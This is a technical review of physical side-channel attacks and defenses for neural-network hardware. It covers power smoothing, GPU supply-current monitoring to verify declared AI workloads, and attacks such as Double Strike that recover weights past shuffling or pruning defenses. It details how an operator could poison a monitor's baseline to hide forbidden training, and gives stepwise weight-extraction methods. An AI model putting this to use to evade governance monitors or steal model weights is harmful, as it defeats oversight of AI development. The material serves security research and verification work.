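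Such swings can damage the electrical grid. Most of the energy in the swings that Choukse and colleagues measured lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz, which overlaps the natural oscillations of long transmission lines (below 1 Hz) and neighboring generators (about 1 to 2.5 Hz). The shafts of large turbines have natural oscillations from about 7 Hz upward. In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida set off oscillations with a driving force of about 200 MW, which stopped only when operators took the unit out of service. Utilities may therefore limit how quickly a data center's power draw changes and how much it varies at critical frequencies.

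Choukse and colleagues built Firefly, a program that monitors how busy each GPU is and starts useless matrix multiplications when activity drops. It has to pause them regularly to check whether the real work has resumed, because the counters register both kinds of work in the same way. Training slowed by less than 5%, but checking the GPUs every millisecond kept many processor cores busy. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a program that runs all the time instead of waiting for a drop, and reports that it completely removed the training pulses on a region-scale cluster.

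NVIDIA has put smoothing into hardware. According to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, its GB300 racks combine three mechanisms:

- A power cap rises gradually at the start of a job, so the grid has time to follow.
- Capacitors in the power supplies absorb short swings while the job runs. They hold 65 joules per GPU and fill about half of the power supply's volume.
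- A "burner" keeps the GPU drawing power when the work stops, then reduces the draw slowly.

In a test during language model training, the new power supplies lowered peak grid demand by 30%. The capacitors can cover a gap of 1,000 W for 65 milliseconds, so longer pauses need the burner or some other source. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes a rack power supply that spreads changes of a few milliseconds over 30 seconds or more, without help from software.

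All of this happens far too slowly to protect weights, which leak in individual clock cycles. A GPU at 920 MHz goes through 920,000 cycles in one millisecond. Even for grid purposes, *From Grid to Chip* (2026) recommends filler work only as a supplement, and considers it generally too slow to suppress resonances in the power converters.

Smoothing could hide slower patterns from someone who measures outside the rack, such as when a training job starts, how long each training step takes, and when the GPUs save their progress. But NVIDIA says that the capacitors in a GB300 rack smooth only the power drawn from the grid and that the fluctuations inside the rack remain, so a technician who can reach a GPU's own supply cable could still measure them. Capacitors in the power supply also do nothing about the radio waves that a GPU emits, so ModelSpy, which reads a network's layers from such waves,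 would probably still work. Filler work on the GPU itself might confuse ModelSpy a little, but programs like Firefly mainly fill the pauses between computations and leave the pattern of the layers intact.

Filler work could make one leak worse. The Hertzbleed attack requires a processor to be close to its power limit, and Firefly can raise a GPU's power to its rated maximum. No one has tested whether this exposes anything useful to an attacker on a GPU.

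Signature attenuation, by contrast, hides differences between clock cycles but not slow changes in the average current, which its feedback loop has to follow or the chip would run short of power. In R-STELLAR, the loop takes a large fraction of a millisecond or more to respond. If an accelerator used the same circuit, any layer that ran for longer than that would still show up in the supply current.

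### Checking workloads from outside

Some researchers want these slow patterns to stay visible. If countries agreed to limit the training of powerful AI models, inspectors would need to check what a data center's GPUs are doing without trusting the operator. Supply current is attractive for this because inspectors can measure it from outside the chip with their own equipment.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, trained a classifier on current recordings from an NVIDIA H200, a data-center GPU. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that the classifier distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy on model families absent from its training data. When the operator disguised the training by mixing in other work, detection fell to between 48% and 88% for one method. A second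 test, which checks for each model update, brought detection back to at least 98%.

Kimpson turned the question around. Instead of learning what training looks like, his detector learns what the permitted work looks like and flags everything else. It works as follows:

1. The operator declares what the GPU will do. In the experiment, this was answering queries with a small language model, or idling.
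2. The inspector clamps a current probe around the GPU's supply cable and records the declared work.
3. For every five seconds of current, software calculates 25 features that describe the shape of the signal but not its strength. It fits a model of what is normal to these features.
4. A separate recording of declared work sets the threshold for an alarm.
5. From then on, the monitor raises an alarm when at least three of five consecutive windows look abnormal.

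The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained forbidden training, including training hidden in five different ways. When the operator alternated between declared work and training, the detector caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The weak point is the recording of normal work that the inspector uses to set the threshold. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the threshold rises to include training. Adding 18 windows of training to 340 windows of normal work was enough to hide one form of training completely, and the monitor showed no sign of a problem. The experiment also covered only a single GPU running a 168-million-parameter model, tiny by current standards, and an operator who didn't adapt to the detector.

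Kimpson didn't test a flattened supply, so the effect of flattening on this method can only be inferred. It depends on the timescale at which the flattening acts. In his recordings, 99.3% of the variation during training lay below 20 kHz, meaning changes that last tens of microseconds or longer. Flattening that acts only on single clock cycles, to protect the weights, would leave most of this signal in place. An inspector could therefore still use the method while a company protects its weights from theft, at least in principle.

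Data-center smoothing is more of a problem because it removes the slow changes in power that inspectors look for. The capacitors in a GB300 rack would affect readings from a meter outside the rack, but not from a probe on the GPU's own cable. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied that kind of distant measurement with simulated power data. It models training as a regular alternation between high power for computing and low power for communication, which is the pattern that grid operators want removed.

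Filler work would also affect the probe on the cable. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the GPU did undeclared work unrelated to AI, so it would probably flag a program like Firefly too. The operator would have to declare the program, and the inspector would have to include it in the recording of normal work. But the filler consists of large matrix multiplications, as does most of training, so a monitor that is set to treat the filler as normal may have more trouble detecting training.

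## Shuffling, added noise and skipped operations

Masking and power flattening are meant to break the link between the data and the current, and both add a lot of overhead. Defenses with less overhead leave the link in place but make it harder to find by changing when each operation happens, adding noise, or skipping some operations. Most of the designs below add no more than about 10% to the running time or the circuit area.

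### Shuffling the order of the multiplications

A chip can add a neuron's products in any order and get the same total, apart from floating-point rounding. *CSI Neural Network* (2018), an early version of Batina and colleagues' microcontroller paper, suggested shuffling the multiplications within each neuron on every run. This hinders CPA, which compares the same moment across many traces, because that moment then corresponds to different weights in different traces.

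Shuffling places the target multiplication at random in one of $N$ time slots. Each slot contains it in only one run out of $N$, so the correlation there drops by a factor of $N$, and the attacker needs about $N^2$ times as many traces. The attacker can do better by adding up the measurements from all the slots. The sum always contains the target, but has $N$ times the noise variance, so the correlation drops by only $\sqrt{N}$ and the attack needs about $N$ times as many traces. For a neuron with 64 weights, shuffling multiplies the number of traces needed by 4,096 if the attacker watches one slot, but by only 64 if the attacker adds up all the slots.

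Shuffling also hides which products the chip has already added, so the attacker can no longer predict the partial sums. The attacker has to target single products instead, where more wrong guesses look like the right one. The rule doesn't account for this advantage.

But the finished total is the same in any order. If the attacker sets every other input to zero, the total is the target product plus the bias, and it appears at the same moment in every run. According to *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025), an earlier shuffling design by Brosch and colleagues therefore included a protection against inputs fixed at zero.

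*BLACKJACK* (Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues, 2023) makes a much stronger claim for shuffling. It counts the possible orders, about 10⁸⁹ for 64 weights, and concludes that an attacker recording 1,000 traces per second would need about 4 × 10⁷⁸ years. This greatly overstates the protection, because the attacker doesn't need to see every order. The paper's attack on an unshuffled network took 100 traces, so by the $N^2$ rule an attack on a shuffled one should need about 410,000, which would take seven minutes to record at the same rate.

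Their measurements don't settle the question. When they shuffled 16 weights, the attack failed with up to 1,000 traces. It took 30 traces without shuffling, so the rule predicts that it would need about 7,700 with shuffling.

### How the shuffle itself leaks

The usual way to shuffle a list is the Fisher–Yates algorithm. It works backwards through the list and swaps each item with a randomly chosen one at or before its position. To choose among seven positions, the program draws a large random number, divides it by seven and keeps the remainder.

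Ganesan and colleagues showed that this division reveals the shuffled order. The small Arm processor they attacked has no division circuit, so it divides by repeated shifting and subtracting. The time and power this takes depend on the numbers being divided. The attacker already knows the divisor, which decreases by one at every step. A classifier trained on known divisions identified the random number with 100% accuracy from a single trace. Division is easier to read than multiplication here because it takes many clock cycles, each of which adds evidence. Once the attacker knows every swap, he puts the pieces of each trace back in their original order and runs CPA as if there had been no shuffling.

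Puškáč and colleagues protect the division by disguising its input. Suppose the program needs the remainder of 12 divided by 7, which is 5:

1. It multiplies 12 by a secret number, say 3, and adds a random multiple of 7, say 14. The result is 50.
2. It divides 50 by 7, which leaves a remainder of 1.
3. It multiplies this remainder by a second secret number, 5, chosen because 3 · 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1. The result is 5, as required. This step uses only additions and subtractions, so there is no division to attack.

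An attacker who reads the division learns 50 and 1, but not 12 or 5. The disguise adds 4% to the running time of an ordinary shuffled network with 100 neurons per layer, and 0.49% to that of one with 1,000. The whole defense adds 4–10% to the running time of an unprotected network.

On a neuron with seven inputs, CPA succeeded after a few hundred traces without protection but failed with 50,000 when the multiplications were in random order. By the $N^2$ rule, 49 times a few hundred traces should have been enough, so shuffling did better than expected, perhaps because the partial sums were unpredictable. But Puškáč and colleagues didn't try adding up the seven slots. Their experiment also doesn't test what is new in their design, because they didn't try to work out the order, and an ordinary, leaky shuffle could have withstood the attack too.

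The disguise also seems to have a weakness. The two secret numbers apparently stay the same from run to run, so in the example a remainder of 1 always leads to position 5. The attacker can sort his traces by the remainder he reads in the first division. Within each group, that swap always moves the same input into the last time slot, so he has a fixed target without knowing the secret numbers. With seven inputs, he would need about seven times as many traces as without shuffling, not 49 times. Nobody seems to have tried this attack.

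Ganesan and colleagues avoid the division by shuffling in hardware. For example, their circuit splits a list of ten weights into 0–4 and 5–9 and gives each half a counter. At every step, it picks a counter at random, uses that counter's current value and then increases the value by one. The finished design has 16 counters for each loop and adds 2.46% to a small chip's area, 3.28% to its power and 0.56% to its running time.

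The counters restrict the order, though. In the example, the first multiplication always uses weight 0 or weight 5. With 16 counters for the weights and 16 for the neurons, certain weights occupy the first slot in one run out of 256. The rule then gives 256² × 100, or about 6.6 million traces, which would take less than two hours at 1,000 per second. Other weights are spread more widely and would take longer.

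A much simpler shuffle can spread operations just as widely. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* describes a design that combines shuffling with masking and starts each layer at a random neuron. If the chip then continues in a fixed order, a layer of $N$ neurons has only $N$ possible orders, but each neuron is still equally likely to land in each time slot. But an attacker who finds the starting point knows the whole order.

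### Random delays and noise generators

A chip can also keep its operations in order but insert random pauses or vary its clock. Each delay shifts everything after it, so the traces drift further out of alignment as the run goes on. Attackers can realign them by recognizing the delays by their shape and cutting them out, or by searching each trace for the operation of interest and discarding the rest. *Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks* (Yan, Chang and Zhang, 2023) adds that random delays don't stop attackers who use convolutional neural networks, which recognize a pattern wherever it occurs. It cites a design with a randomly varying clock that raised the number of traces needed to attack the AES cipher 100-fold, to 800,000.

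A noise generator draws random extra current. The number of traces an attacker needs grows in proportion to the total noise variance, so a large array, which is already noisy, needs a lot of added noise to make the attack much harder. In a 128×128 array of independent processing elements, forcing the attacker to collect ten times as many traces takes added noise with nine times the variance of the whole array. A generator built from similar elements working on random data would need about 147,000 of them. About 384 elements that all switch on and off together would produce the same variance, because their variations add up instead of partly canceling.

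Plain noise protects inputs better than weights. An attacker who wants the weights can repeat the measurement and average the noise away, but can't do this for an input that the chip processes only once.

### AIAShield: noise designed to mislead

Yan and colleagues' defense, AIAShield, replaces random noise with a pattern that is the same in every run of a given network, so averaging doesn't remove it. It protects the network's structure against attackers who use machine learning to identify the layers from a power trace. The pattern makes small changes to the trace that mislead the attacker's model, much as altered images mislead image classifiers. To choose the changes, the defender trains a version of the attacker's model and calculates which ones would mislead it most. The changes are produced with ring oscillators, which are loops of logic gates that switch continuously while they are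 on.

AIAShield has one mode that tries to make the recovered layers as wrong as possible and another that steers the attacker toward a specific bad design. The second mode is useful because a network with the wrong structure can still work well. When plain random noise protected networks that classify MNIST digits, the attacker's versions needed nearly as many corrections as the originals had layers, yet they reached 96.1% accuracy after training, compared with 95.4% for the originals.

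The decoy worked better on the CIFAR-10 photographs than on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the original networks averaged 60.3% accuracy, while the structures the attacker recovered reached 42.9% with AIAShield and 51.8% with random noise. AIAShield lowered the attacker's accuracy only to 93.8% on MNIST, where even the worst design Yan and colleagues could find was 92.5% accurate. The defense increased the number of lookup tables by about 10% in a small version of NVDLA running on an FPGA at 10 MHz.

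AIAShield also worked against four attack models other than the one used to design its noise. But those models were apparently trained on traces recorded without the defense. An attacker who knows about AIAShield could add similar noise to their own training networks and train a model that works despite it. The defense probably does little to protect weights, since a pattern that is identical in every run doesn't affect CPA.

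### Changing the arithmetic or the layout

A **residue number system** stores a number as its remainders after division by several fixed numbers. With 7, 8 and 9 as the divisors, 10 becomes (3, 2, 1) and 3 becomes (3, 3, 3). Multiplying the matching remainders and dividing each product by its divisor again leaves remainders of (2, 6, 3). These represent 30, the only number from 0 to 503 with those three remainders. The chip does most of its work on these small numbers and converts the result back at the end.

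*Defending CNNs Against Power Side-channel Attacks* (2026) applies this to LeNet-5, a small image network, on an FPGA. Resistance to CPA improved by up to three times before the conversion back to ordinary numbers and two times after it, with no loss of accuracy. These gains are small for this field. The remainders resemble the shares used in masking, but they contain no randomness, so the same number always has the same remainders. An attacker who knows the system can predict the remainders instead of the full number, with fewer possible values to test for each one.

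**Channel-level parallelism** changes which multiplications happen at the same time. *Defending Side-Channel Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks with Channel-Level Parallelization* (Zhu, Lin and Zhou, 2025) starts from the usual layout, in which the chip processes each kernel's products together. It proposes a version that multiplies one input value at a time by weights from several channels at once. In a simulated shared-FPGA setting, this lowered the average success rate of an attack on the weights from 97.13% to 5.46%.

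With this protection, about 24% of the attacks on LeNet-5 succeeded, compared with fewer than 4.5% of those on the larger VGG-16 and MobileNet. The LeNet-5 version processed six channels together, while the others processed at least eight. This fits the limit of about eight elements that Brosch and colleagues found for CPA when elements share an input. Ways around that limit, such as subtracting recordings made on a second device, should therefore apply here too.

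### MACPruning: leaving out random pixels

A neural network can often recognize an image with some of its pixels missing. *MACPruning* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2025) uses this tolerance as a defense for microcontrollers. In every run, the program ignores a random selection of pixels and skips their multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) in the first layer. The defense protects only this layer because an attacker normally needs its outputs to attack the next one.

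Skipping a MAC moves all the later ones forward in time and removes a product from the partial sum. An attacker who expects the usual sequence therefore looks at the wrong moment and predicts the wrong value. If the program keeps each pixel with probability ½, any particular sequence of choices up to the $j$-th MAC occurs in one run out of $2^j$. By the same squared rule as for shuffling, the number of traces needed for the $j$-th weight increases by a factor of

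$$R = 4^j$$

The fifth weight already needs 1,024 times as many traces, which exceeds the thousandfold increase that Ding and colleagues consider sufficient. In their measurements on a microcontroller, the signal weakened about as fast as the formula predicts.

Dropping half of all pixels at random lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.35% relative to the original. To reduce this drop, Ding and colleagues train a map of the most important pixels, which the program never skips. With 40% of the pixels on the map and half of the others kept at random, accuracy fell by 1.72% and the running time rose by 0.61%. They cite overheads of 18% for an earlier shuffling defense and 127% for masking.

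The exponential growth in the number of traces depends on the attacker not choosing convenient inputs, but the threat model allows him to choose them. If he sets all the earlier pixels to zero, skipping them changes only the timing, not the partial sum. Suppose he wants the 33rd weight and the program may skip any of the 32 pixels before it. The most likely case is that 16 of them run, which happens 14% of the time, and the target operation itself runs half the time. The target therefore appears at one particular moment in 7% of runs, so he needs about 200 times as many traces, rather than $4^{33}$ times as many. He would still have to distinguish between candidate weights when one is twice the other, as with the first weight of any neuron.

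### Double Strike: reading the skips from the trace

Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026), in *Double Strike*, broke MACPruning without needing such inputs. The program first checks whether a pixel is on the map of important ones. If it isn't, the program checks a random bit and either carries out the MAC or skips it. These three paths contain different instructions and take different amounts of time, so each leaves its own pattern in the trace. The attack uses the patterns to undo the defense:

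1. The attacker identifies the patterns for important, executed and skipped MACs, using his knowledge of the program.
2. He slides the patterns along each trace and labels every MAC. Important pixels stay in the same places in every run, so he keeps the largest group of traces that agree on where they are and discards the rest.
3. In his copy of each input image, he sets the skipped pixels to zero. His predicted partial sums then match what the chip calculated in that run.
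4. He cuts out the pieces of the trace that belong to important MACs and joins them together. The new traces line up, and he runs ordinary CPA on them.

The target was a small network on a microcontroller at 7.37 MHz, with five neurons in its first layer and 8-bit weights. Casalino and colleagues attacked seven weights per neuron, five of them important, with 50,000 traces:

| Program and attack | Important weights recovered | Other weights recovered |
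|---|---|---|
| No defense, ordinary CPA | 24 of 25 | 10 of 10 |
| MACPruning, ordinary CPA | 3 of 25 | 0 of 10 |
| MACPruning, Double Strike | 24 of 25 | 10 of 10 |

MACPruning therefore stopped the attack it was designed for, but Double Strike did as well against MACPruning as CPA did against an unprotected network. Both attacks missed only one weight, and it was the same weight.

The attacker unexpectedly recovered the less important weights, even after cutting their MACs out of the traces. On this processor, a weight can also leak during the next MAC, which was an important one in both positions tested. If $k$ skippable MACs came in between, the weight would leak during the next important MAC only when the program skipped all $k$, so the attacker would need $2^k$ times as many traces.

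Removing the "if" statements wouldn't fix the problem. Without them, important and randomly kept MACs look alike, but skipped ones still look different, so the attacker can mark a pixel as important if the program never skips it. A pixel that the program keeps half the time has about a one-in-a-million chance of being kept 20 runs in a row, so a few dozen correctly labeled traces are enough to reconstruct the map. Casalino and colleagues therefore blame the decision to treat important pixels differently, not a mistake in the code. A program could carry out a dummy MAC instead of skipping, but then every weight would stay in its own time slot and the defense would lose much of its effect.

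An attacker could probably extend the attack to the rest of the network. They could set the unimportant pixels to zero, calculate the first layer's outputs from the important weights alone, and then attack the second layer, which MACPruning doesn't protect. Casalino and colleagues didn't try this.

Their experiment had other limits. They gave the attacker the correct earlier weights at each step, and they reimplemented MACPruning because the original code wasn't public. The original measurements used a microcontroller running at 168 MHz, where the patterns might be harder to read. An accelerator that runs many MACs at once would also hide individual skips better, but skipping one MAC would save it little time.

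### Testing against an attacker who knows the defense

Ding and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about MACPruning and combines predictions for all the possible sequences of skipped MACs, but they called this attack "only theoretical" because it would be so difficult. Double Strike doesn't have to combine the sequences, because each trace shows which one occurred.

Software shuffling also stopped ordinary CPA until someone attacked the step that produced the random order. Randomizing an operation's position protects the operation only if an attacker can't recover that position, and a random choice that changes what the chip does next is likely to show up in the trace. Testing such a defense without attacking its random choices therefore reveals little about how secure it is.

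A better test would give the attacker the design and let them adapt to it. Against shuffling, the attacker would try to recover the order and add up the time slots. Against AIAShield, they would train the attack model on traces recorded with the noise switched on. The test would also need enough traces, since 1,000 can't rule out an attack that should take 7,700. Such tests are easier when designers publish their work in full. Casalino and colleagues have released their version of MACPruning along with their analysis tools and traces.
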